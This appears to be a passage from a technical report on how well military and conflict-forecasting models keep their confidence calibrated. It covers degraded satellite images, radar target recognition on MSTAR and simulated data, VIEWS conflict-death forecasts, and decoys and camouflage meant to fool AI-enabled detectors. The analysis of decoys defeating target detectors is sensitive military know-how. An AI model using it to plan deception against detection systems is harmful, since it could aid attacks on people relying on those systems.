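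Calibration on clean images barely predicted which of the 16 encoders would be best calibrated under cloud. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which takes the number of encoder pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite order, and divides the difference by the total number of pairs. Between calibration on clean images and calibration under grade-3 cloud, τ was 0.07, meaning that the rankings agreed on about 64 of 120 pairs, compared with 60 expected by chance. At grade 5, τ was 0.04. Accuracy rankings carried over better, with a τ of 0.39 at grade 3, or agreement on about 83 pairs. Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE on clean images, 0.064, and the lowest under grade-3 cloud, 0.09.

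With only 16 encoders, each value of τ is imprecise. The ECEs on clean images were also close together, between 0.020 and 0.064, so their order may be partly due to chance. But the same loss of agreement appeared under cloud, noise and blur. Calibration rankings under grade-3 and grade-5 cloud agreed much better, with a τ of 0.72, which suggests that tests on moderately degraded images predict calibration rankings under severe conditions better than tests on clean images do.

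The encoders trained on satellite images were about as accurate as the others on clean images, but their average expected calibration error (ECE) was higher at every grade of all three kinds of damage. On the five datasets with a label for every pixel, which the researchers tested with noise and blur, their ECE also rose by a larger factor from its value on clean images. Under the most severe blur, it averaged 4.75 times the clean value, compared with 3.47 times for the encoders trained on photographs. Under the most severe noise, the ratios were 8.30 and 7.34.

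A possible reason is that the satellite-trained encoders' descriptions of an image changed less when the image was damaged. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, they averaged 0.82, compared with 0.61 for the photograph-trained encoders. The small classifier on top then receives input similar to that from the undamaged image, so its confidence stays high. The evidence is only correlational. Panopticon, a satellite-trained encoder, made fewer confident errors than any other encoder even though its descriptions also changed little. The two groups also differ in size, design and training methods, any of which could explain the gap.

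Scarce training data had a similar effect. When the researchers cut the share of images used for training from 75% to 1%, the accuracy ranking stayed fairly stable (τ = 0.75) but the calibration ranking changed more (τ = 0.28). Calibration was also worst with the least data. Developers of a classifier for rare enemy equipment are likely to have few training images.

The damage in all these tests was simulated, and retraining the whole encoder might change the results. EarthShift, a benchmark by Doerksen and Kerner (2026), covers real changes of region, sensor and date. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that models tested on it lost roughly 15 to 20% of their performance in new conditions, that satellite-trained models had no advantage, and that the method of retraining made little difference to accuracy. These losses are much smaller than those under grade-3 cloud, so natural changes may also do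 less harm to calibration, but EarthShift measures only accuracy and cannot confirm this.

### Corrections fitted on clean images

Lehmann and colleagues fitted a temperature for each encoder on 400 clean images per dataset, then applied it to the degraded ones. Under grade-3 cloud, temperature scaling raised the average ECE of the satellite-trained encoders from 0.400 to 0.403, and that of the photograph-trained ones from 0.241 to 0.251. Some encoders changed more, with the ECE of Prithvi-v2-300 falling by 0.066 and that of Swin-Tiny rising by 0.069. Swin-Tiny may have been underconfident on clean images, in which case its fitted temperature would have raised its confidence under cloud as well.

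On average across the 15 trained encoders, ensembles lowered the ECE under grade-3 cloud slightly, by about 0.02 from about 0.33. The effect varied widely under grade-5 cloud, where an ensemble cut the ECE of one encoder from 0.62 to about 0.44 but raised that of Prithvi-v2-300 by 0.027. Each ensemble consisted of five small classifiers on top of the same encoder, so these results are weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained encoders.

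Replacing the small classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud with little change in accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Under grade-5 cloud, where the average ECE was about 0.50, halving it is a reduction of 0.25, compared with an increase of about 0.07 on clean images. By that crude measure, the Gaussian process is worth using only if more than about a fifth of the images are that cloudy. It was also harder to fit. The first version gave unstable results for several encoders, and the researchers had to change its design.

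A second sensor can supply information that adjusting a model's probabilities cannot. Radar, for example, works in almost any weather. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) describes a land-cover model that combines optical and radar images. Some other models in the paper's comparison were consistently overconfident in cloudy areas, while the combined model's confidence stayed close to its accuracy.

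### Abstaining when confidence is low

Passing doubtful cases to an analyst removes errors only if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, withholding the least confident tenth of the labels raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank to nothing as damage to the images increased. Part of this decline is arithmetic. Withholding a tenth of the labels, all of them wrong, would raise accuracy from 84% to 93%, but from 15% to only 17%.

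A fairer measure averages the error rate among the remaining labels across every possible rate of abstention. It then subtracts the average that a perfect ordering of the cases would achieve, so zero is the best score. The encoders averaged 0.038 on clean images, 0.187 under grade-3 cloud and 0.201 under grade-5 cloud. If every encoder had the average accuracy, a random ordering would score about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28. Low confidence therefore still identified some errors under cloud, but much less reliably than on clean images.

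Many of the remaining errors came with high confidence. In a separate analysis, about 10% of the degraded images received a wrong label at more than 90% confidence, even though the damage had changed the encoder's description of these images more than it did for a typical image. A rule that accepts every label above 90% confidence would accept all of these errors. A cruder rule that withholds every label under heavy cloud would catch the errors caused by that cloud, but would also discard the correct labels for heavily clouded images.

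### From simulated to real images

Developers who can't photograph a target often train on simulated images, and may have to calibrate on them too. In a September 2026 workshop paper, *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues tested whether such calibration holds on real photographs. (SAR stands for search and rescue here, not radar.) The task was to recognize the terrain around a four-legged robot in a mock disaster site. The dataset had 1,240 images, but the test used only 52 simulated and 72 real ones, all from a single site that existed both as a simulation and as a physical arena.

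One model, a classifier, labeled small patches of each image as ground, grass, gravel or wood. The other, a version of the detector YOLO, labeled individual pixels and left the rest of the image blank. The researchers fitted each correction on separate simulated images and applied it unchanged to the real ones.

| ECE on real images | Patch classifier | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.403 | 0.035 |
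| Temperature scaling | 0.067 | 0.642 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.071 | 0.248 |

Both corrections transferred for the patch classifier because it was overconfident by almost the same amount on simulated and real images. Its average confidence was about 99% on simulated images, where it was right 60% of the time, and about 98% on real ones, where it was right 58% of the time. A correction that lowers 99% to 60% is therefore nearly right for both. This was not a hard test of recalibration under shift, because the gap between confidence and accuracy barely changed. The rise in uncorrected ECE from 0.385 to 0.403 could be due to chance. When the researchers treated whole images, not patches, as the independent units, the 95% interval for the change ran from −0.022 to +0.059.

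For YOLO, the relation between confidence and accuracy did change between simulated and real images. Only 54% of its scored pixels were right on simulated images, compared with 98.5% on real ones. Temperature scaling lowered its confidence to suit its accuracy on simulated images, which left its confidence at roughly 34% on real images.

YOLO's uncorrected ECE of 0.035 on real images is also much less impressive than it looks, because it covers only the pixels that the model labeled. Those made up 6% of the simulated images but only 1% of the real ones. In a new theater, a target detector could similarly achieve a low ECE by reporting a few obvious tanks at high confidence and missing the rest. A commander could then mistake a road with undetected tanks for an empty one. Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend reporting calibration error together with the share of the scene that the model labels.

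The researchers also tried conformal prediction on the patch classifier. Ordinary split conformal prediction always returned all five possible labels at every coverage target from 80% to 95%. The classifier put nearly all its probability on one label even when it was wrong, so 87% of the calibration scores were practically at their maximum, and so was the cutoff. The cutoff stayed there when the researchers weighted the calibration cases by their resemblance to the real images. Adaptive conformal inference, which received the true label after each prediction, reached 90.7% coverage for a 90% target, but its sets averaged 3.5 of the five labels, too many to be much help in choosing where a robot should step.

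### Radar images of military vehicles

Public research on recognizing military vehicles by radar relies heavily on one collection of images, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force's research laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA produced in the late 1990s. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that the released images show ten types of ground vehicle from every side. These include T-62 and T-72 tanks, BMP-2 and BTR-70 armored carriers, a truck and a bulldozer.

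Researchers test classifiers on MSTAR under standard or extended operating conditions. In standard conditions, the test images show the same individual vehicles as the training images, in the same configuration, but are usually taken at a slightly different depression angle (how steeply the radar points down). In extended conditions, the test images differ more from the training images. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020), a survey of work on MSTAR, lists the most common versions of these extended conditions.

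| Condition | What differs from training |
|---|---|
| Standard | Angle of 15° instead of 17° |
| Extended: angle | Angles of up to 30° or 45°, with three vehicle types |
| Extended: version | Other variants of the BMP-2 and T-72 |
| Extended: noise | Artificial noise, up to ten times as strong as the signal |
| Extended: occlusion | 10% to 50% of the target hidden |
| Extended: resolution | Detail as coarse as 0.7 m instead of 0.3 m |

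Researchers still use these conditions. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), for example, tests networks trained at 17° on images taken at 30° and 45°. The test conditions resemble some wartime changes, such as an enemy fielding a new variant or parking a tank under a net. But they change one thing at a time, and the vehicles and surroundings come from the same measurement program.

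Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf report that backgrounds in MSTAR are so strongly linked to the vehicles that a program can score well even when the target has been cut out of the image. A network that recognizes the field instead of the tank could be accurate and well calibrated on MSTAR, then become inaccurate and poorly calibrated when the tank moves. The survey also counts more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended ones, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. Unlike an army, researchers also know in advance which images their model will be given.

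Calibration results on MSTAR are much harder to find than accuracy results. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Kim, 2025) reports ECEs for three networks trained on images described as taken at 15° and tested on a mixture taken at 17° and 30°. The ECE was 0.011 for a plain convolutional network, 0.034 for ResNet-18 (a common deeper design), and 0.183 for a network made only of convolutional layers.

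The third network's failure did not show in its validation results. It classified 98.6% of the validation images correctly, which came from the same conditions as the training images, but only 76.4% of the test images. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on the test images was about 95%. One training pass earlier, its test accuracy had been 93.3%. A developer without labeled images from the new angle could not have known which of the two versions to keep.

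Temperature scaling barely helped the third network, lowering its ECE to 0.169, and left ResNet-18 unchanged at 0.034. It doubled the plain network's ECE to 0.021. That network had classified every validation image correctly, so lower temperatures fit the validation data better, and the fitted value was 0.031. With two labels, a lead of 0.1 in raw score normally gives a confidence of 52%, but dividing the lead by 0.031 raises the confidence to 96%. An army will have the same problem if it recalibrates a model on exercises so easy that the model never fails.

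Lee and Kim propose a correction that uses a Gaussian process to predict the error in a network's confidence from the internal signals of all its layers. Their preferred version lowered the ECE of the worst network from 0.183 to 0.085. A version that summarizes the signals differently lowered it only to 0.122 and raised the ECE of the plain network from 0.011 to 0.014. Choosing between the versions requires labeled images from the new conditions, which the developer lacks.

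The size of the shift behind these figures is unclear. Lee and Kim report 3,671 training images at 15°, but Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf give that number for 17° and list only 3,203 at 15°. The two angles may have been switched. The survey's list of commonly used targets contains 863 images at 30°, so probably no more than a quarter of the 3,502 test images were taken at that angle. Pooling the two angles hides how badly calibrated the networks were on the 30° images. The tests show that networks with similar validation results can differ greatly in calibration after a modest change, but they don't show how any of the networks would perform at 45° or on a new variant.

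### Classifiers trained on simulated radar images

*Soft Segmented Randomization* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers simulate radar images of foreign vehicles that they cannot scan. They build a three-dimensional model of the vehicle, using photographs and video if they have no drawings, and calculate how radar waves would reflect from it. To study how well this works, the Air Force Research Laboratory released a dataset in 2019 called SAMPLE, which pairs about 1,300 real radar images, some of them from MSTAR, with simulated images of the same vehicles at the same angles. The simulated vehicles stand on a uniform rough surface, so the background's brightness and speckle differ noticeably from those in the real images.

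Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), researchers from the US Navy and Air Force, found that this difference can reduce a classifier's accuracy almost to chance. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, they trained networks on the simulated images and tested them on the real ones. Accuracy ranged from 11% to 26%, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten types. When they added random noise to the training images, strong enough that the images looked like neither the simulated nor the real ones, accuracy rose to between 73% and 92%. The researchers suggest that the noise made the networks rely less on the background and on single pixels.

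Those higher figures are somewhat optimistic, because Rainey and colleagues chose the noise level that worked best on the same real images. A developer with no real images would have to guess the level. The 50 networks trained at each noise level differed only in their random starting weights, yet at the best level their accuracy on real images ranged from 73% to 92%. A developer who had trained one network could not tell from simulated images where in that range it would fall, so no single correction fitted on simulated images could suit both the least and the most accurate networks.

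A few real images of the target would help. In *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024) take a network trained on other data, then train it further and calibrate it with a small amount of measured radar data. They turn the calibrated confidences into prediction sets. They consider both closed problems, in which every vehicle belongs to a known type, and open ones, in which some do not.

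With so few measured images, the coverage of conformal prediction sets can fall well short of its target by chance. With 19 calibration images and a 90% target, about one calibration set in twelve gives true coverage below 80%, even without distribution shift.

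## Forecasts of armed conflict

Forecasts of conflict deaths are easier to check than most military probabilities because someone usually tries to count the dead after a battle, whereas a targeting crew may never learn what a vehicle was. VIEWS, an early-warning system run from Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts deaths in fighting that involves at least one government. It makes monthly forecasts for every country and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares about 55 kilometers across. According to *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a project report from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts for internal planning, but the researchers rarely learn how because of political sensitivities. Canada's defense department and armed forces also run their own forecasting contest, for which VIEWS supplies data and technical advice.

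### A few wars account for most deaths

Randahl, Williams and Hegre (2025), in *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict*, used monthly records for each country from 2000 to 2022. About 86.7% of these country-months had no deaths, and the deadliest 1% accounted for nearly three quarters of all deaths. The data cover 191 countries, so 1% of a year's country-months is about 23. A war that stays among the deadliest all year accounts for 12 of these, so a year's evidence about the largest wars may come from only two or three wars.

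With data like these, an average is a poor measure of risk. Suppose one forecast gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, and another gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of two. Both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first includes a chance of disaster. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*, therefore want models to forecast a probability for every possible number of deaths.

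Those probabilities depend heavily on recent violence. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) explain that past conflict is often the only detailed, fast-changing information available to a model. Economic and political data arrive late, exist only for whole countries, or barely change from month to month, so models are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will start. A war in a previously peaceful country is the hardest to predict, because the most useful input is zero until the fighting begins.

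Forecasts can change quickly even for wars in progress. In late 2025, VIEWS more than doubled its projection of 2026 deaths in Sudan within a month, though the new figure was still below the roughly 7,200 deaths already recorded there in 2025. PRIO (2025) notes that VIEWS forecasts tend to err on the conservative side. A projection can reasonably fall below the previous year's total because it averages over possible futures, including some in which the war ends. Researchers would need data from many similar wars to find out whether the model gives those futures the right probability.

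### Intervals that mostly cover peace

Randahl and colleagues tested conformal prediction on one of the models in VIEWS, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with 64 inputs, including topics extracted from news articles. Their intervals were meant to contain the true number of deaths 90% of the time. The table compares standard conformal prediction with several alternatives.

| Method | All months | Months without deaths | Months with deaths |
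|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal | 92% | 98% | 52% |
| Resampled past errors | 90% | 100% | 29% |
| Poisson distribution | 90% | 99% | 32% |
| Quantile regression | 99% | 100% | 89% |
| Conformal, two bins | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Conformal, seven bins | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Standard conformal prediction met its guarantee, which applies only to average coverage across all months. Peaceful months make up 86.7% of the data, so a method that covers all of them can reach 90% overall by covering only a quarter of the months with deaths. The method based on resampled errors came close to doing this. Coverage from standard intervals also fell as the number of deaths rose, so it was lowest in the months that matter most.

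A country that goes to war moves from the non-violent group, where the standard intervals have 98% coverage, to the violent group, where they have 52%. If half of all country-months became violent and nothing else changed, overall coverage would fall from 92% to 75%.

The fix is to compute a separate cutoff for each range, or bin, of deaths. In the version with seven bins, the first contains only zero, the second covers one or two deaths, and the last covers 149 or more. Nobody knows which bin a future month will fall into, so the method tests every possible number of deaths against the cutoff for that number's bin.

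Suppose a model forecasts 4 deaths, and the calibration set gives these cutoffs for its error:

| Possible number of deaths | Largest error allowed | Numbers included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 to 20 | 10 | 1 to 14 |
| 21 or more | 60 | 21 to 64 |

The resulting interval is 0 to 14 or 21 to 64 deaths. A single cutoff of 6, set mostly by peaceful months, would have given 0 to 10. Users who find the gap between the two ranges confusing can fill it in, which widens the interval further. Randahl and colleagues found that binned intervals were wider on average than the alternatives, and that more bins made them wider. They show the widths only in a chart, so it is hard to judge how much precision a planner would lose.

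Binned intervals, like separate cutoffs for each class, keep their coverage under label shift, but a new war may also change the model's errors within a bin. If nine in ten violent months belong to continuing conflicts and the intervals cover 95% of those months, average coverage could be 90% even with only 45% coverage in the first month of a conflict. The open-ended top bin has a similar weakness because it treats months with 150 and 10,000 deaths alike. In a simulation with two bins, coverage in the upper bin averaged 90%, but was 100% in its lower half and 80% in its upper half.

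The table also does not show how the method performs in a new war. Randahl and colleagues split the country-months at random, with 70% for training, 20% for calibration and 10% for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times. A random split can put Ukraine's data for March and May 2022 in the training set and its data for April in the test set. The researchers acknowledge that this ignores the order of events and that exchangeability is unlikely to hold fully in practice. In a footnote, they report that a single split by time gave similar results. The binned intervals had nearly the right coverage, slightly too low in the tails, while the standard intervals again covered too many peaceful months and too few of the deadliest. They give no figures for this test, which is closer to real use than the main one.

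### A country with no record of war

Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, forecast a simpler outcome and did split their data by time. They put every country-month into one of four states:

- **peace**, with no deaths this month or last month;
- **escalation**, with deaths this month but not last month;
- **war**, with deaths in both months;
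- **de-escalation**, with deaths last month but not this month.

A Markov model assumes that the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Each state can lead to only two states, one of which may be itself, so there are 64 possible paths over six months. The researchers wanted a set of paths that would contain the true one at a chosen rate.

The months in a country's record aren't exchangeable, because a month of war tends to be followed by another. The method therefore shuffles blocks of months. It adds a possible future to the record and cuts the whole sequence into blocks, each beginning with the state in which that future ends. Shuffling these blocks doesn't change the number of each kind of transition, so every order is equally likely under the Markov model. The method rejects the possible future if it fits the estimated transition probabilities much worse than the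 endings of the shuffled sequences do.

Basarkar and colleagues calibrated the method on data up to December 2024 and tested it on the first one to six months of 2025. Across 86 countries, coverage was close to the target at every length. A rival method estimated the transition probabilities by counting, then added the most probable paths to a set until their total probability reached the target. These sets tended to cover too much at low targets. At a target of 100% they sometimes covered too little, because counting gives zero probability to any transition that a country has not yet experienced.

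This is better evidence than a random split provides, but with 86 countries, a coverage rate near 80% has a standard error of about four percentage points, even if the countries are independent. The four states also don't distinguish between scales of fighting, so one death a month counts as war just as 10,000 do. The sets can also be too large to be useful. In a simulation based on the real transition rates, six-month sets with 95% target coverage contained an average of 50 of the 64 paths.

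The researchers left out the other 105 countries, most of which had almost no record of conflict, and used Sweden to show why. Sweden's record was 420 months of peace. The counting method estimated a 100% chance that peace would continue, so its set contained a single path, six more months of peace. The result was the same with only six months of history.

Conformal prediction erred in the opposite direction. If a proposed path ends in peace, each of Sweden's 420 months becomes a separate block. This allows so many possible orders that any path with violence looks unusual, and the method accepts only unbroken peace. If the path ends in another state, no block can begin until that state first appears, so all 420 months form one fixed opening piece and there is little or nothing to shuffle. When only one order is possible, there is no evidence against the path, and the method accepts it at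 random with a probability equal to the target coverage. Of the 64 paths, 48 end in a state other than peace, and Sweden's set contained many of them. Here too, six months of history gave much the same result as 420.

The conformal set for Sweden is valid, because it would contain the true path at the stated rate, but useless for planning. The counting method's set is as small as possible and rules out war. Basarkar and colleagues compare the problem to Laplace's question about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After something has happened T times in a row, Laplace's rule estimates the chance that it will happen again as (T + 1)/(T + 2). Applied to six further months, the rule gives Sweden a 1.4% chance of at least one month with deaths after 420 peaceful months, and a 46% chance after only six. Unlike the other two methods' results, this estimate depends on the length of the record. But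 the 1.4% also depends on Laplace's assumption that all rates were initially equally plausible, which Sweden's history cannot test.

The researchers also tried adding an artificial month of peace after the forecast period. This reduced Sweden's set to one path when they used 420 months of history and nine paths when they used six. However, they can't guarantee the method's coverage, and it assumes that the country will be back at peace by that added month. That assumption excludes much of the danger for an army worried about an attack on a peaceful neighbor.

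The share of paths in a conformal set that end in conflict is not the probability of conflict, because the set counts a barely plausible path the same as a very likely one. In the one-year sets for the Central African Republic and Ethiopia, most paths ended in conflict, which Basarkar and colleagues nevertheless describe as indicating a high chance of conflict.

### Forecasts fixed before the events

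The VIEWS prediction challenge prevented teams from fitting their models to the outcomes. In late June 2024, thirteen teams submitted their final forecasts for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. They also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data available by the previous October. Each forecast was a set of up to 1,000 possible death counts drawn from the model's probability distribution.

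The organizers used three scores, and lower is better on all of them. The main one is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx,

where F(x) is the forecast probability of at most x deaths, y is the true number, and 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x has reached y and 0 before that. Suppose a forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. If nobody dies, it scores 0.1² × 101, or about 1. If 101 people die, it scores 0.9² × 101, or about 82. For a forecast of a single number, the score is simply the size of the error.

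The second measure, a log score, divides possible death counts into 11 ranges and depends only on the probability given to the range that contains the true count. The penalty is about 1 point if half the draws fall in that range and about 10 if none do. The third, the interval score, is the width of the 90% interval plus 20 times the distance between the interval and any true count outside it. An interval of 0 to 100 scores 100 if 50 people die and 1,100 if 150 die.

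None of these metrics measures calibration alone. A model can improve its CRPS by better separating dangerous months from safe ones, even if its probabilities are no better calibrated. The interval score combines coverage with interval width and the size of the misses, so readers cannot work out the coverage from it.

Hegre and colleagues compared the entries with four simple benchmarks. The first always forecasts zero deaths. The second repeats the last known month's count, with some random variation. The third, called "conflictology", treats the country's last 12 known monthly death counts as 12 equally likely outcomes. The fourth draws random months from the past 20 years of data for the whole world. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-Based Conflicts Using Observed Markov Models* (Randahl and Vegelius, 2024) lists the country-level scores for 2018 to 2023, some of which follow.

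| Forecast | CRPS | Log score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeFinder | 44.9 | 0.68 | 807 |
| Observed Markov model | 45.9 | 0.58 | 868 |
| ConflictForecast | 47.5 | 0.62 | 770 |
| *Conflictology* | 49.4 | 0.65 | 874 |
| *Random months worldwide* | 56.2 | 1.14 | 1,101 |
| *Always zero* | 56.8 | 1.59 | 1,137 |
| Brandt's negative binomial mixed model | 132 | 1.08 | 2,277 |
| *Last month repeated* | 158 | 1.14 | 3,137 |
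| Brandt's negative binomial additive model | 9.5 million | 0.72 | 187 million |

(Benchmarks are in italics.) Only six of the 16 entries had a better CRPS than conflictology. Two entries, ConflictForecast and Randahl and Vegelius's observed Markov model, beat all four benchmarks on all three scores. The additive model in the last row shows why one score isn't enough, since it usually gave a reasonable probability to the right range, but some of its forecasts included impossible numbers of deaths. Randahl and Vegelius describe their model as well calibrated, though none of these scores can establish that.

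A few wars dominate the CRPS. For the always-zero forecast, nine of the ten largest country-month penalties came from Ethiopia and Ukraine. The end of a war can worsen a model's score as much as the start of one. In 2023, repeating the last known month scored 679, compared with 54 for always forecasting zero. A forecast that is too low can't be wrong by more than the number of people who died, so most of the 679 must come from predicted deaths that did not occur.

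The forecasts for 2024 and 2025 were a stricter test. In February 2025, PRIO reported that conflictology, the simple benchmark, led the early rankings for both countries and grid squares. Among the country models, the observed Markov model came second and Brandt's negative binomial mixed model third. On the 2018 to 2023 data, Brandt's model had scored more than twice as badly as always forecasting zero, so a government choosing a model by past score would have rejected it.

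The model by Mittermaier and colleagues finished first among the submitted entries at the grid-square level for the full year. They do not give its scores for that year or its margin over conflictology. Their team works at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, at a center that the German defense and foreign ministries fund. Their model first estimates the probability of any deaths in a square, then a distribution for the number of deaths if there are any.

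On the 2018 to 2023 data, its CRPS was lower than that of the always-zero forecast in every year, but only slightly (0.130 against 0.144 in 2018, for example). Nearly all forecasts score close to zero because about 99% of squares have no deaths in a given month. To find out whether such small differences matter, the researchers simulated forecasts with some predictions of violence moved to the wrong squares. In 2018, misplacing another 10% raised the CRPS by 0.018. Their best models' average lead of 0.007 over the best benchmark is therefore about the same as the effect of misplacing roughly 4% of the violent squares in an otherwise perfect forecast.

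How a test treats peaceful places can change the ranking. When the researchers ranked the forecasts country by country, their model came fifth of six on the CRPS, because it gives every square a small chance of violence and about half the countries had none in a typical year. On only the countries with deaths, it came first. Weighting all countries equally therefore rewards forecasters who rule out war wherever there has been none, which is the error the counting method made with Sweden.

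Coverage is even less informative at this level. The always-zero forecast's "90% interval" runs from zero to zero, yet it covers about 99% of outcomes. It would be more useful to report coverage separately for squares with deaths, as Randahl and colleagues did for countries, but the challenge's scores do not include it. Mittermaier and colleagues say only that their intervals are "still fairly wide".

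The year was also a limited test of how well the models forecast new wars. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) counts conflict deaths from August 2024 to July 2025, nearly the same period. Ukraine had the most, with 57,166, followed by Israel and the Palestinian territories with 17,427, the Democratic Republic of the Congo with 14,537 and Sudan with 10,506. Fighting in all of these places had begun before the teams' data ended in April 2024. A benchmark based on the assumption that the next year will resemble the last should do well in such a year, and badly when a major war starts somewhere new.

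### Scoring a language model's forecast of war

Language models usually forecast a war by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether one country will strike another before the end of the month. To test a model's probabilities fairly, researchers have to ask the questions before the events, as the VIEWS organizers did, or use a model whose training data end before the events and that can't look up the answers. Otherwise the model may score well only because it had access to reports of the outcomes.

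One measure that looks natural but does not test calibration is one minus the mean absolute error. If an event has a true probability p and the model says q, the expected absolute error is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p).

When the true probability of an event is below 50%, this measure is smallest on average if the forecast is zero, and when the true probability is above 50%, it is smallest if the forecast is 100%. A model can therefore score better by stating more certainty than is justified. If 20 of 100 feared attacks take place, for example, a model that gave each attack no chance of happening scores better than one that gave each a 20% chance.

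| Forecast for every attack | One minus mean absolute error | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated and scores better on both the Brier score and ECE. But the forecaster who ruled out all 20 attacks scores better on one minus the mean absolute error, for which higher is better. The same happens with real conflict data. When Mittermaier and colleagues reduced each forecast to its single most likely number of deaths and measured the absolute error, always forecasting zero had the lowest error, or tied for it, in three of the six years.

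A proper score can still mislead if the record of outcomes is incomplete. Datasets of conflict deaths rely mostly on news reports, and Mittermaier and colleagues warn that the share of violence that gets reported is hard to establish and probably varies from place to place. Language models also learn about distant conflicts largely from published text, including news reports. If journalists can't reach a region, a model may predict little violence there and the dataset may record little. The forecasts would then look calibrated even if many people had died.

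## Enemies who adapt to the model

Enemies respond to an army's trust in its detector, whereas fog degrades the images regardless. If enemies learn that drones attack whatever the software labels a launcher with 90% confidence, they have a reason to build decoys that get that label and score, and to disguise their real launchers. The distribution shift is then likely to be worst where the army relies on the model most.

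An enemy can exploit a model's good record. Suppose an army checks 1,000 alerts during quiet months, finds that 90% were right, and begins to fire without checking alerts first. An enemy who kept his decoys in storage during those months lost little by waiting, and he can now use them against an army that has stopped checking. Past storms are a fair guide to future ones, but an enemy's past behavior is a weaker guide because he can wait to change it until the army trusts the model.

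### Four decoys for every launcher

Suppose a detector scores each alert at 90%, and 90 out of 100 alerts are launchers. The enemy then sets up four decoys for every real launcher. If the decoys are convincing, the detector flags them as often as real launchers and gives them the same score.

| | Launchers flagged | Decoys flagged | Other false alerts | Score | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
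| No decoys | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Four convincing decoys per launcher | 90 | 360 | 10 | 90% | 20% |
| The same, with half the launchers hidden | 45 | 360 | 10 | 90% | 11% |
| Four poor decoys per launcher | 90 | 90 | 10 | 90% | 47% |

If a share a of alerts was right before, and the enemy adds k decoys per launcher, each r times as likely to be flagged as a real one, the new share is

a / (1 + akr).

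A detector that was more accurate on the old data would hardly help. Even if it had never given a false alert before, only 20% of its alerts would be right once the four convincing decoys were in place. Decoys don't have to be very good to work. The poor ones in the table trigger an alert only a quarter as often as a real launcher, so four of them cause as many false alerts as one perfect copy. West Point's Modern War Institute argues that weapons with automatic threat recognition create a need for "good enough" decoys, and warns against spending heavily on perfect ones.

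Correcting for base rates by counting alarms makes the error worse. With 460 alerts instead of 100, this correction yields an estimate of 450 real launchers and raises the score from 90% to 98%.

The army can also misread its own results. If a crew fires at a decoy, sees an explosion and records a destroyed launcher, the alert is counted as correct. The recorded share of correct alerts can then stay at 90% while the true share is 20%.

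### Decoys and camouflage in recent wars

Both sides in Ukraine use decoys on a large scale. *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation, found that a Russian factory was building hundreds of decoy drones to overwhelm air defenses. According to Ukrinform's summary of the investigation, these drones look the same on radar as armed ones, and a Ukrainian electronics expert estimated that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones sent at Ukraine. If so, an operator who assumed that every drone on the radar was armed would be wrong more than half the time.

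Ukraine uses fake launchers and vehicles. Forces News describes an inflatable rocket launcher, and Kyiv Post describes copies of advanced weapons built from scrap. On July 7, 2024, Russia published a video that it said showed two Patriot air-defense launchers and a radar being destroyed near the port of Yuzhne. The commander of Ukraine's air force replied that the missile had hit decoys. An analyst scoring the targeting decision would have had to choose between the two accounts.

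Some recent camouflage seems to be aimed at software. In late May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian supply trucks covered in white stripes or swirls. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) compares them with the "dazzle" patterns that the British navy used in the First World War to make a ship's course and range harder to judge. It also mentions that Russian crews began covering bombers with old tires in 2023. A year later, the chief technology officer of US Central Command said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane with tires on its wings.

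Nobody has published a measurement of how well either trick works in the field. In *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a France 24 report republished by Modern Ghana, researchers say the result depends on the drone's sensors, since a thermal camera detects engine heat and not the pattern on a truck. One Russian military blogger doubted that the stripes would affect modern software at all. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory, points out that remote human operators still fly the drones, and a person can easily see a striped truck.

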